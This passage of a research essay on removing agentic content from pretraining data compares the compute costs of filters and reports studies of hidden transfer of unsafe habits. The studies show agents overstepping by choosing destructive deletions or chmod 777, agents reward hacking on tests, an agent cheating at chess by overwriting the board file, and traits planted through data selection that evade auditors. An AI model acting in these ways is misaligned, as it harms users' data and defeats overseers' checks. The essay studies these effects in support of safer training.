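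The record for the rowing post would show that a forum member wrote the account on a certain date. The hidden variables would include "the disk was full of old log files", "the member deleted them" and "deleting them brought the site back". Thousands of similar accounts would make all three probable. If the volunteer had written "I was determined to get the site up before the regatta", the model would treat the sentence as evidence about what the volunteer wanted, not as a goal of its own. The method would also handle LawZero's example, "My goal is to destroy the world", which a filter for agentic content would miss.

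None of this removes knowledge of how to act. To explain the post well, the model must learn that people delete old files when a disk is full, and that doing so works. A programmer could turn the model into an agent by repeatedly asking it how likely the site is to recover if someone deletes the files, restarts the server or buys a larger disk, and carrying out the most promising action each time. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want any agency to sit in separate code that people can inspect, with the model's own estimates of harm as a check on each action. They say their guarantees do not rule out other agentic uses. The design therefore targets drives that a model might absorb from human writing, not the skills.

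The method is also still a design. The paper sets out requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm. It assumes, without testing, that a model can learn to judge truth in subjects where nearly all the data is hearsay. The Scientist AI would not start from a pretrained language model, so a developer could not just apply the method to an existing corpus and then train as usual.

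Adding "a forum member wrote" to an ordinary corpus would not have the same effect. For an ordinary language model, the log-probability of the recast sentence splits into two parts,

log p(attribution) + log p(quotation | attribution).

The second part still trains the model to produce the volunteer's words, including every step of the repair. The attribution only adds context, as a marker does, and anyone who begins a prompt with "a forum member wrote" would restore the old behaviour.

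## What each method costs to run

Rewriting looks like the expensive way to remove agentic content and dropping like the cheap one. For a large model, though, nearly all of these methods cost little compared with the training itself, and two rules of thumb are enough for a rough budget. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the model also has to work backwards from its errors to adjust its weights. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the training rule as

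C = 6NT,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

If a classifier with N_c parameters reads the same text once, it uses

2N_cT / 6NT = N_c / 3N

of the training compute. The number of tokens cancels out, so only the sizes of the two models matter.

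### A budget for two models

The medical token classifier is a natural example, but its size needs checking. Rathi and Radford call it a 224-million-parameter model, and it consists of two models that read in opposite directions. They count an earlier pair of 61-million-parameter models as 122 million altogether, which suggests that 224 million is also the size of one model. Their list of model sizes confirms this. It gives 224 million for a single model with 14 layers, each 896 numbers wide. A standard layer of that width has about 12 × 896² weights, so 14 layers have 135 million, and a table of roughly 100,000 vocabulary entries adds 90 million. The pair therefore has about 448 million parameters. (Looking up a vocabulary entry takes almost no arithmetic, so the true cost is perhaps 40% lower than the budget below assumes.)

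Screening documents with a word list first can reduce the amount of text a classifier has to process. In *Deep Ignorance*, the list flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, which then went to a classifier with 395 million parameters. The reported compute for the classifier step, 6.92 × 10¹⁹ operations, corresponds to about 88 billion tokens, or 18% of the corpus. The flagged documents were evidently about twice as long as average, as one would expect if longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms. The budget uses the 18% figure.

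A rewriting model uses two operations per parameter for each token of old text it reads and each token of new text it writes. The budget assumes that the new text is as long as the old.

| Job | Operations, 70-billion model | Share of training, 70-billion model | Share of training, 1.8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier reads everything | 9.0 × 10²¹ | 0.21% | 8.3% |
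| Word list, then classifier on the flagged text | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| 7-billion model rewrites 5% of the text | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.33% | 13% |
| 7-billion model rewrites all the text | 2.8 × 10²³ | 6.7% | 259% |

Running the same classifier costs a negligible fraction of what it takes to train the large model, but a noticeable fraction for the small one. Rewriting the whole corpus would cost two and a half times as much as training the small model. Published experiments mostly use small models, so they make filtering look relatively more expensive than it would be for a leading developer. A developer who trains several models on one filtered corpus also has to filter it only once.

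The budget leaves out the compute needed to build the classifier, which doesn't grow with the corpus. Rathi and Radford trained each half of their classifier on about 18 billion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. That is 12% of the compute used to train their largest model, and more than the classifier used to process that model's training text. It would be about 0.001% of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

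A developer can also use a better classifier when the training run is larger. With 1% of the training compute, they could run a 2.1-billion-parameter classifier over the whole corpus for the 70-billion-parameter model, but only a 54-million-parameter classifier for the 1.8-billion-parameter model. The nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, which Rathi and Radford used only on a sample, could process the whole corpus for the 70-billion-parameter model with about 4% of the training compute. For their own largest model, it would have taken 1.7 times the training compute. Classifier size matters for agentic content because a classifier that has to follow a plan across a page probably needs to be larger than one that recognises drug names.

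The two-operation rule is unreliable for very long texts because it leaves out the computation for comparing each token with all the earlier ones. If the small classifier read a 91,000-token agent transcript in one piece, those comparisons would take several times as much computation as everything else. But most known transcripts are in labelled collections, so they can be found without a classifier.

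### Where documents and tokens differ in cost

Scoring every token takes almost the same amount of compute as scoring every document. Rathi and Radford use the same two models, one reading in each direction, for both their token classifier and their document classifier. The models produce 1,792 numbers for each token, half from each model, which takes nearly 900 million operations. The token classifier then turns these numbers into a score with a weighted sum, which takes about 3,600 more. Recording which tokens to remove takes one bit per token, or 1.25 terabytes for 10 trillion tokens.

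Token labels take more work to obtain than document labels, but little extra compute. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of 128,000 documents. Even if these averaged 10,000 tokens each, reading them with Gemma would take only about half as much compute as training the small classifier. The extra work was in setting up the labelling method, including thresholds that they chose mostly by inspection. A document classifier needs one label per document, which a language model can assign from a written definition.

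Document filters can also take shortcuts that wouldn't work for a token filter. A developer can reject a whole website by its address, judge a page by its opening, or stop reading at the first passage that disqualifies it. A token filter has to process the whole document because there may be another passage to remove. Word lists can reduce the work for both kinds of filter, but less for a token filter. In the medical corpus, only 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so even a perfect word list would have let the token classifier skip less than a quarter of the documents. For agentic content, a word list would probably either miss many repair stories or flag most of the web.

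Masking takes much more compute than finding the passages. The model still processes a masked token as context and backpropagates through it, so the token takes almost as much compute as any other. The token filter in *DETER* masked 9.2% of all tokens at its most balanced setting. If the 70-billion-parameter model masked that share, about 3.9 × 10²³ operations would go to tokens it isn't learning to predict, more than forty times what the classifier uses. To learn to predict as many tokens as before, the model would have to process 10% more text. Replacing each passage with a row of placeholders has the same drawback, but joining the text on either side or inserting a single marker avoids it.

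Some of the compute used on masked text is useful, because that text helps the model predict what follows. But cutting still has a compute advantage over masking, which a comparison of classifiers would not show.

Dropping documents and cutting passages both leave less text, and the developer may want to replace what was removed. If a document filter drops 18% of the corpus, as the medical filter did, the developer needs 12.2 trillion tokens to end up with 10 trillion. Classifying the extra text raises the classifier's share of the training compute only from 0.21% to 0.26%. The difficulty is finding another 2.2 trillion tokens of equal quality. Without them, the developer has to repeat text, accept worse text or train on less.

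This loss probably matters more for larger training runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured how strictly to filter two web corpora for quality. The best choice shifted from keeping the top 3% of the text toward keeping the top 10% as the training compute grew. For one corpus, the fitted rule was

F = 0.006 · C^0.14,

where F is the best percentage to keep. This gives 10% at 10²³ operations and about 17% for the 70-billion-parameter run. For the other corpus, the best share grew faster and was already 30% at 10²³ operations. These are extrapolations, and they concern filters for quality, not safety. They do suggest that large runs need text that smaller runs can afford to discard. A bigger model therefore makes precise removal both relatively cheaper and more valuable.

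### What *Deep Ignorance* paid

The *Deep Ignorance* team published an itemised account of its filtering compute. The most thorough version, with the word list and classifier applied to all the data, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the compute for training one model. (The team measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token in training, not six, partly because its software repeated some calculations to save memory. With the standard six, the share would be about 1.15%.)

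| Job | Share of the filtering compute |
|---|---|
| Writing synthetic training documents for the classifier | 51% |
| Labelling web documents with a large language model | 17% |
| Training the classifier | 2% |
| Running the classifier on the corpus | 29% |

About two-thirds of the compute went into examples for the classifier. The compute needed for the examples and for training the classifier is nearly fixed, and would be about 0.004% of the training compute for the 70-billion-parameter run. The team expects filtering to take a smaller share of the compute if a better word list sends fewer documents to the classifier, and suggests that the share may also fall for larger models.

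But operation counts can understate the time a job takes. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usual for training, so the chips could have done about 10²² operations in that time. Even if the run included all the work in the table, it used less than 3% of that capacity. Training normally uses much more. If training ran at 30% to 50% of full speed, it took roughly 17,000 to 29,000 chip-hours, and filtering took between a tenth and a sixth as many. Better software could probably bring filtering much closer to training's efficiency, but until then developers should budget for chip time as well as operations.

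### UltraX: editing by short commands

A model can edit a document without writing it all out again. In *UltraX*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model to write short editing commands, which an ordinary program then carries out. The commands are meant to remove menus, advertisements and broken formatting from web pages. The method has four steps.

1. A large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, cleans two million sample documents. Its instructions are adapted to the kinds of clutter in each corpus.
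2. A program compares each cleaned document with the original and turns the differences into commands. The commands can keep or remove the whole document, remove a range of lines, replace a string of characters or add a line.
3. The small model trains on about 1.6 million of these examples.
4. The small model reads each new document with numbered lines and writes commands for it. The program discards ambiguous commands and applies the rest.

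On FineWeb, a general web corpus, the small model left 36% of documents unchanged, removed 3% and edited the rest, using an average of 2.3 commands per edited document. The edits removed 8.5% of the tokens. The team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens from each of five corpora. On every corpus, the model trained on edited text averaged 0.7 to 1.1 points higher across ten general tests than the model trained on raw text. On FineWeb, the average rose from 45.1 to 46.1, and the model trained on edited text had reached 45.5 after 16 billion tokens.

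Zhao and colleagues don't report the total compute, but it can be estimated from the budget rules. An average FineWeb document has 685 tokens. If a command takes 30 tokens, the small model writes about 6% as much as it reads. Leaving aside the line numbers and the fixed instructions, it would use about 0.3% of the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model. That is less than a twentieth of the compute a seven-billion-parameter model would need to rewrite everything. For the team's own test models, the small model would use about 15% of the training compute.

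The examples again required a large fixed amount of compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so at 800 tokens per document, cleaning the samples took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. That exceeds the compute used to train one of the test models.

Commands like these could remove agentic passages, but UltraX would need changes. Its training data excludes examples that replaced a string of 150 characters or more. The 200-token repair in the rowing post is several times that length, so the model could remove it with its usual commands only if it took up whole lines. Most line removals on FineWeb covered three lines or fewer. UltraX also keeps the original text when the commands look abnormally repetitive. This is sensible when the worst outcome is a leftover advertisement, but a safety filter would need to set such documents aside or drop them.

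### DataOrchestra: choosing a treatment for each chunk

*DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and uses a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the orchestrator, to choose whether to drop, keep or clean each chunk. If the orchestrator chooses cleaning, it also selects one or more of three steps. A 600-million-parameter model can delete useless lines, and a four-billion-parameter model can repair damaged text or add explanations. For each rewrite, the orchestrator writes an instruction specific to that chunk.

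To train the orchestrator, the team had a much larger model propose treatments for sample chunks, then carried them out and checked the results. They removed steps that changed little or did harm, and improved the instructions for rewrites that lost information or introduced errors. This produced about 300,000 examples. In use, the orchestrator dropped or kept unchanged about 35% of chunks, which saved the compute needed to clean them.

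The team estimated the compute needed to process 40 billion tokens with each of several methods. The table lists these estimates in units of 10¹⁸ operations, along with the average score on 11 general tests for a 500-million-parameter model trained on each method's output.

| Treatment | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.6 |
| Dropping poor chunks | 52 | 38.9 |
| Dropping, then deleting useless lines | 97 | 39.1 |
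| Dropping, then one full rewrite of the rest | 824 | 38.6 |
| Dropping, then all three cleaning steps on the rest | 1,236 | 39.6 |
| DataOrchestra | 782 | 40.0 |

DataOrchestra used 37% less compute than applying all three steps to every remaining chunk, and it scored higher. Dropping alone achieved about half of DataOrchestra's gain over raw text with 7% of its compute. Rewriting all the remaining text used far more compute than dropping alone and scored slightly lower. DataOrchestra raised the score of a seven-billion-parameter model from 44.8 to 47.7, so it still helped at this larger size.

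A small test model can be misleading because data processing takes much more compute relative to training when the model is small. Training the 500-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens took about 60 of the same units, so DataOrchestra's processing used 13 times as much compute as the training. At the same compute per token, processing would take about 4.7% of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

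An agentic version could drop tool logs, keep ordinary pages and edit posts like the rowing club's. It would have to judge more than one chunk at a time, since a repair can begin in one chunk and end in the next. The agentic filter should run after the third cleaning step. In that step, Huang and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to spell out the goal and strategy behind a piece of reasoning, which could put back some of what an earlier filter had removed.

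The compute such a system used would depend mainly on how much text it sent for rewriting. An orchestrator of the same size would use 0.8% of the 70-billion-parameter model's training compute to read the corpus. Xu and colleagues found a workflow in roughly 14% of web segments. If the orchestrator sent 14% of the text to a seven-billion-parameter rewriter, the rewriting would add another 0.9%. The same two steps would take about 68% of the training compute of a 1.8-billion-parameter model.

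## Agent transcripts with the unwanted actions removed

A filter that is precise and takes little compute can still fail if a model can learn the unwanted behaviour from the text that remains. Sometimes a reader can infer what was removed, as with the repair in the rowing post. Text written by a language model may also carry that model's habits in a form that no reader would notice, as the paraphrases by the dolphin-loving model did. Agent transcripts pose both problems, because models write nearly all of them.

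### A deletion habit learned from safe tasks

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained one agent on another agent's transcripts after removing every transcript that mentioned deletion. The experiment had five steps.

1. They fine-tuned a "teacher", the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, such as a spam account.
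2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or generating reports. None of these tasks called for deletion.
3. A filter dropped every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, which covered words from "delete" and "purge" to "clean" and "trash".
4. A "student", a fresh copy of the same model, trained on the remaining plans.
5. The student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. It could choose a destructive tool or a milder one, such as archiving the file or flagging it for review.

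The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the model without fine-tuning. Students nearly always avoided destruction when the prompt forbade it, so training had mostly changed what they did without instructions.

Part of the increase was unrelated to deletion. Dang and colleagues trained one control student on plans by a teacher that had practised random harmless tasks, and it chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials. A better control used a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one, and its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. All these teachers wrote brief plans that committed to an action at once. A student that learns to act without checking first will sometimes pick a destructive tool just because it is available.

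The experimenters therefore built a second test in which the agent's commands took effect and the agent had up to eight turns. The agent could inspect a file or look up a policy first, and these steps were not scored.

| Model | Destructive action first | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 4.9% | 11.2% |
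| Student of the deletion-biased teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Once the students could investigate, the control students' first actions were almost as safe as the original model's, but the biased teacher's student still chose a destructive action first about five times as often as either control. This is better evidence of a transferred habit than the 35.5% figure, which partly reflects general haste.

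The size of the effect is very uncertain. The three training runs behind the 35.5% average gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The training sets were tiny, averaging 145 plans of about eleven words each. An earlier version of the evaluation, with only 20 tasks, had found larger effects, and Dang and colleagues withdrew one of their earlier conclusions after the bigger test. But they found the same pattern with larger models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A 14-billion-parameter student chose a destructive action first in 33.1% of trials, compared with 3.8% for the original model. A 32-billion-parameter student did so in 22.8% of trials, compared with 6.6% for its original model.

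A stricter filter did not help. The team added an AI auditor and told it to reject any plan that hinted at getting rid of something, and any plan it was unsure about. In a small check, it caught all five destructive plans that avoided the filtered words and passed all three harmless ones. It removed only one more plan from the training data, a call to a purging tool that a flaw in the word patterns had let through. The new students averaged 41.8%. Removing that one plan changed the result of one run from 8.8% to 27.8%, which reflects the instability of such small experiments more than the effect of the auditor.

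### One command rewritten in place

Dang and colleagues also tried editing only the unwanted parts of transcripts. In this variant, the unwanted habit was using the command "chmod 777", which lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. The teacher wrote longer transcripts of safe command-line tasks, and the team replaced each 777 permission with a stricter one and kept the rest.

They tested the student on TerminalBench, a set of realistic command-line tasks. The student issued permission commands in 26 tasks, and in two of them (7.7%) the first such command gave everyone full access. The original model issued permission commands in 85 tasks, and the first one never gave everyone full access. If the two full-access cases were distributed at random across all 111 tasks, both would be among the student's 26 about 5% of the time. The team ran the evaluation once and bases no claims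 on it.

Comparing 7.7% with 35.5% doesn't establish that editing passages works better than dropping transcripts, because the experiments differ in almost everything else. One concerned the choice of a tool and the other a setting within a command, and they used different tasks and training settings. The permissions teacher also showed its own habit in only about half of the test tasks, so it may have had less to pass on.

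Rewriting also turned each edited command into an example of an agent choosing safe permissions, so the student was trained on the opposite of the teacher's tendency. Cutting the command would have removed the bad example without adding a good one. A fair comparison would start with three copies of one set of transcripts, drop the affected transcripts from the first, cut only the commands from the second, rewrite the commands in the third, and then train many students on each copy. Dang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

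### What could have carried the habit

The student was never trained on the dropped plans, so they can't explain the result directly. Dang and colleagues considered the style of the remaining plans, the actions they contained, and the set of tasks they covered.

The biased teacher's plans averaged between 9 and 14 words, while the original model wrote about 65 words for the same tasks. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two sets apart perfectly. But the control teachers wrote in the same clipped style, and their students did not become destructive once they could investigate, so style can explain the haste but not the preference for deletion.

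The biased teacher and the reversible-action teacher also chose different actions. A classifier could often distinguish their plans using only the sequence of tools. However, the biased teacher's surviving plans used the milder tools, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious.

The most troubling possibility is that the set of surviving tasks affected the results. The filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's plans in the three runs, leaving plans for only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 task prompts. It removed almost none of the control teachers' plans. The students' rates of destructive first actions were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, respectively, so the run that lost the most plans produced the most destructive student.

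This could happen if the biased teacher mentioned deletion mainly in tasks about old or unwanted data. The filter would then remove those tasks, and nothing in the remaining plans would look wrong. But the student would see no examples of an agent handling old data without destroying it, while the control students would see many.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Across ten conditions, students usually showed more of the teacher's habit when fewer plans survived, but chance alone could produce a pattern that strong about one time in nine. A strongly biased teacher could also produce this pattern, even if the choice of surviving tasks had no effect, because it would mention deletion more often and have a stronger habit to pass on. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the filter kept most of the plans, and the habit still passed to the student. Dang and colleagues add that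 there may be nothing in the text that carries the habit. Training a copy of a model on the teacher's text moves its weights toward the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share habits that don't appear in the text.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a case where people can read the text that carries the unwanted behavior. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each had one incorrect test. Their instructions encouraged the model to cheat by treating that test as a special case in its code. They kept only the honest solutions and trained a fresh copy of the model on them, without the instruction to cheat. That copy cheated more than the original model on new problems of the same type. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell.

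The training set had 146 solutions, many of which the team checked by hand. The final code contained no cheating, but half of the written reasoning mentioned the tests, and about a third included a stated intention to pass them. Training on the same solutions also made GPT-4o cheat more. In two other OpenAI models that already cheated often, it reduced cheating, though training with the instruction left in reduced it more. The team concluded that readable reasoning caused at least part of the effect, since a purely hidden signal should not have spread to other models.

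This result suggests that if a developer excises an agent's harmful command but keeps the reasoning that led to it, the student may learn to think about the harmful action and later carry it out. Dropping the whole transcript would remove both the command and the reasoning. But a rule for dropping transcripts would still miss ones like these, in which the agent considers cheating and then acts honestly, unless the filter also checked the reasoning.

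### A filter that leaves a pattern

One commenter on the cheating experiment suggested that the filter might create pressure to cheat. Some problems leave so little room for cheating that a model inclined to cheat can only talk about it. If the filter removes the problems where cheating comes naturally, the remaining examples may all reward such talk. The experimenters replied that they had picked honest solutions from ten attempts per problem, so many problems where cheating comes naturally stayed in the data. Their reply weakens this explanation for their own results, but filtering could still have this effect in other datasets.

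Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that the choice of which examples to keep can plant a trait by itself. They worked with preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. To plant a habit of answering in Spanish, they wrote an instruction s that told a model to respond in Spanish, and gave each example the score

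score = [log p(better | s) − log p(better)] − [log p(worse | s) − log p(worse)].

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer after reading the prompt, with or without the instruction s. The score is high if the instruction makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers kept the examples with the highest scores and trained a new model on them. The new model answered in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish.

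They attribute this to a fairly simple structure in a model's log-probabilities. They approximate each instruction and each example as a list of numbers, and the instruction's effect on the example depends on how well the two lists line up. Most examples have nothing to do with Spanish but still line up very slightly with the instruction. Thousands of examples that line up in the same direction can change the model, even though each one has almost no effect alone.

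A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each selected example pushes the model 0.01 units toward a habit, and also pushes it one unit forward or backward at random in some unrelated direction. After n examples, the pushes toward the habit add up to 0.01n, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about √n. The totals are 1 and 10 after 100 examples, but 250 and about 158 after 25,000, so the push toward the habit eventually becomes the larger one. An auditor who reads examples one at a time would see only the push of 0.01.

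*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used the same method at about that scale. A one-billion-parameter model selected 25,000 examples from 740,000, once for flattery and once for malice. Both traits passed to the selecting model and to four unrelated ones. Transfer through selection therefore crosses between model families more easily than most hidden transfer does.

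Any filter that drops documents selects data in a broadly similar way, so it could accidentally shift a model's behaviour. The shift would probably be much smaller than these deliberate effects, because the experimenters aimed at one behaviour and kept only 3% of the data, whereas a safety filter aims at something else and usually keeps most of the corpus. Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect selection to work less well outside preference data, because ordinary training examples are less varied and already push the model toward some other behaviour.

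Still, a filter for agentic content could easily skew the corpus. If it drops every support thread in which somebody repairs a fault, the remaining threads will mostly be ones where people complain and nobody acts. Cutting only the repairs would keep the full range of faults, but every thread would end before the fix. Checking documents one at a time would reveal neither pattern. A developer can at least compare the subjects, lengths and sources of the text before and after filtering, much as Dang and colleagues counted the prompts that survived.

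Hu and colleagues offer a more general check, which searches for a short written instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the dataset. For lists of numbers written by a model that preferred a particular animal, it identified the right one in 18 of 20 runs. For the selected preference data, it usually recovered an instruction that reflected flattery or malice, and for randomly chosen data it nearly always found a bland one. It also recovered the hidden preference from some datasets that had failed to change a student model, so a harmless result with one student doesn't prove that the data is clean. But they tested the method mainly on data with one planted trait, and a web corpus would contain many influences.

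### Cheating at chess after training on numbers

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found hidden transfer of an agentic habit through text that contained no actions. Their agent played chess against a program that it could beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that stored the positions of the pieces. They added a fixed pattern to the internal state of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which made it cheat. They then had the altered model continue 100,000 lists of numbers and trained three copies of the original model on the results.

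The copies tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Control students, which trained on numbers from an unaltered model or from models altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%. Each student played only 64 games, but all three copies showed a large increase.

No filter for agentic content would have removed a list of numbers. But the setup favoured transfer, because the students were copies of the teacher and learned from its probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each step. Those probabilities contain much more information than the numbers the teacher wrote, and someone who collects transcripts from the web gets only the written text.

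In another of the team's experiments, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly built neural network, a skill the student could not have had beforehand. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text learned part of the skill, while one trained on the written text alone learned only the format of the answers. Written text could strengthen an existing skill, though. After a teacher had practised counting letters, training a copy on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the copy's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The same approach did not help Nemotron, a model from a different family, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

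These results partly support the view, in lecture notes from MIT, that hidden effects mostly amplify tendencies a model already has. The neural-network experiment is an exception, since the student gained a new skill from probabilities, but the view seems to hold better for ordinary text. If so, hidden signals would have less to amplify in a model whose pretraining data contained little agentic content. Nobody has trained such a model, but transcripts added later might affect it less than they affected the students in these experiments, whose pretraining data was not filtered for agentic content.

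Researchers also disagree about whether hidden transfer depends on a particular training method. Most of the experiments use LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in its training, but in only 12.9% when tested with none, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Pretraining adjusts all the weights and has no fixed instructions, so on this account it should be fairly safe from hidden transfer.

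But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small model while training all of its weights. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a LessWrong post, reports transfer with LoRA add-ons of every size, although larger ones needed many more distinct examples. When the trait came from selected preference data instead of generated numbers, larger add-ons picked up more of it. The effect therefore probably isn't limited to LoRA, though it seems fragile under many ordinary conditions.

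Timing may also matter. Tang and colleagues took copies of a 160-million-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on lists of numbers generated by a teacher model. Early copies picked up little of the teacher's preference for an animal, and later copies usually picked up much more. Agent transcripts mostly enter in mid-training, when a model may be most likely to pick up such signals. The experiment used only animal preferences and very small models, so it doesn't measure the risk from agent transcripts, but it is a reason to test mid-training data first.

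### Missing steps in human-written text

Dang and colleagues suspect that transfer happens because a student's weights move toward those of a nearly identical teacher. That mechanism would not apply to the rowing post, which a volunteer wrote. Even between models from different families, their evidence for transfer is weak. A Qwen student trained on the Llama teacher's plans chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of its three runs fell to 3.6%. In Llama, harmless plans alone had raised the rate by more than that 9-point difference.

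Dang and colleagues also deliberately gave their teacher a strong bias. The experiments don't show whether an ordinary agent with a mild bias toward deletion would pass on much less of it, or whether the bias would spread further through billions of tokens than through a few thousand words. The researchers advise testing the teacher and the student on ambiguous tasks as well as inspecting the transcripts. This is easy for a labelled collection but impossible for a web page whose author is unknown, and the web now contains a good deal of model-written text.

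The ability to infer removed content does carry over to human-written text. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) removed one to three sentences from stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, and asked 20 language models to fill the gaps. Another model rated how well each answer fitted the surrounding text. The average rating was 3.80 out of 5, and a model with only two billion parameters did best. The models had more trouble with short texts and with gaps at the beginning or end.

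The ratings measured whether a filled-in passage was plausible, not whether it matched the missing one. A plausible step is often enough for a model to learn how to act. In the rowing post, for instance, deleting files would fix the problem, whatever the volunteer actually did. Transcripts can be even more revealing. If a developer cuts an agent's deletion command but keeps the computer's response, a message such as "3 files removed" reveals the missing command.

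These models filled the gaps while reading, and the test did not show that a model trained on text with gaps learns the missing step. But before training, a developer could run a similar test by cutting a sample of passages and asking a capable model to fill them in. If the model regularly restores the unwanted action, the developer should cut more of the surrounding text or remove the whole document.

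Dropping the document does not solve the problem if the clues are spread over many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about five cities, using code numbers in place of the cities' names. Each statement gave only the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified a city, but when they asked the model which city a code stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time. The model had none of the statements in its prompt and did not write out any reasoning.

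In another of their tasks, the model saw individual input-output pairs from simple functions and could often write down the function's definition, though it struggled with more complicated functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks they gave to both. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to matter yet in situations relevant to safety. But those models are now very old, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a reason not to rely on that judgement today. They were also unsure what would happen in pretraining, where irrelevant documents might hide the clues but greater variety might help a model combine them.

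Agentic content leaves many such clues. A manual explains that web servers stop when a disk fills up, a price list describes a tool for clearing old logs, and a status page reports that a site recovered after "maintenance". A filter would keep all three because none shows anyone pursuing a goal, but together they describe a repair. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in their drug experiment, where a model combined permitted facts into a harmful answer.

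Plain descriptions can also change what a model does. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text about an invented chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German. A page stating that good administrators always check the disk first could have a similar effect, even though it doesn't show anyone doing so.

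These results are still far from competent agency. The models inferred a city, a formula or a simple rule of behaviour, each of which fits in one sentence. Repairing a server takes a chain of guesses and checks, each depending on the last result, and no experiment has tested whether a model can infer how to do this from text that never shows it being done. If it can, neither dropping whole documents nor cutting passages would be enough to keep it from learning the skill. Otherwise, removing worked examples would limit the model's skill even if every fact about disks and log files stayed in the data.
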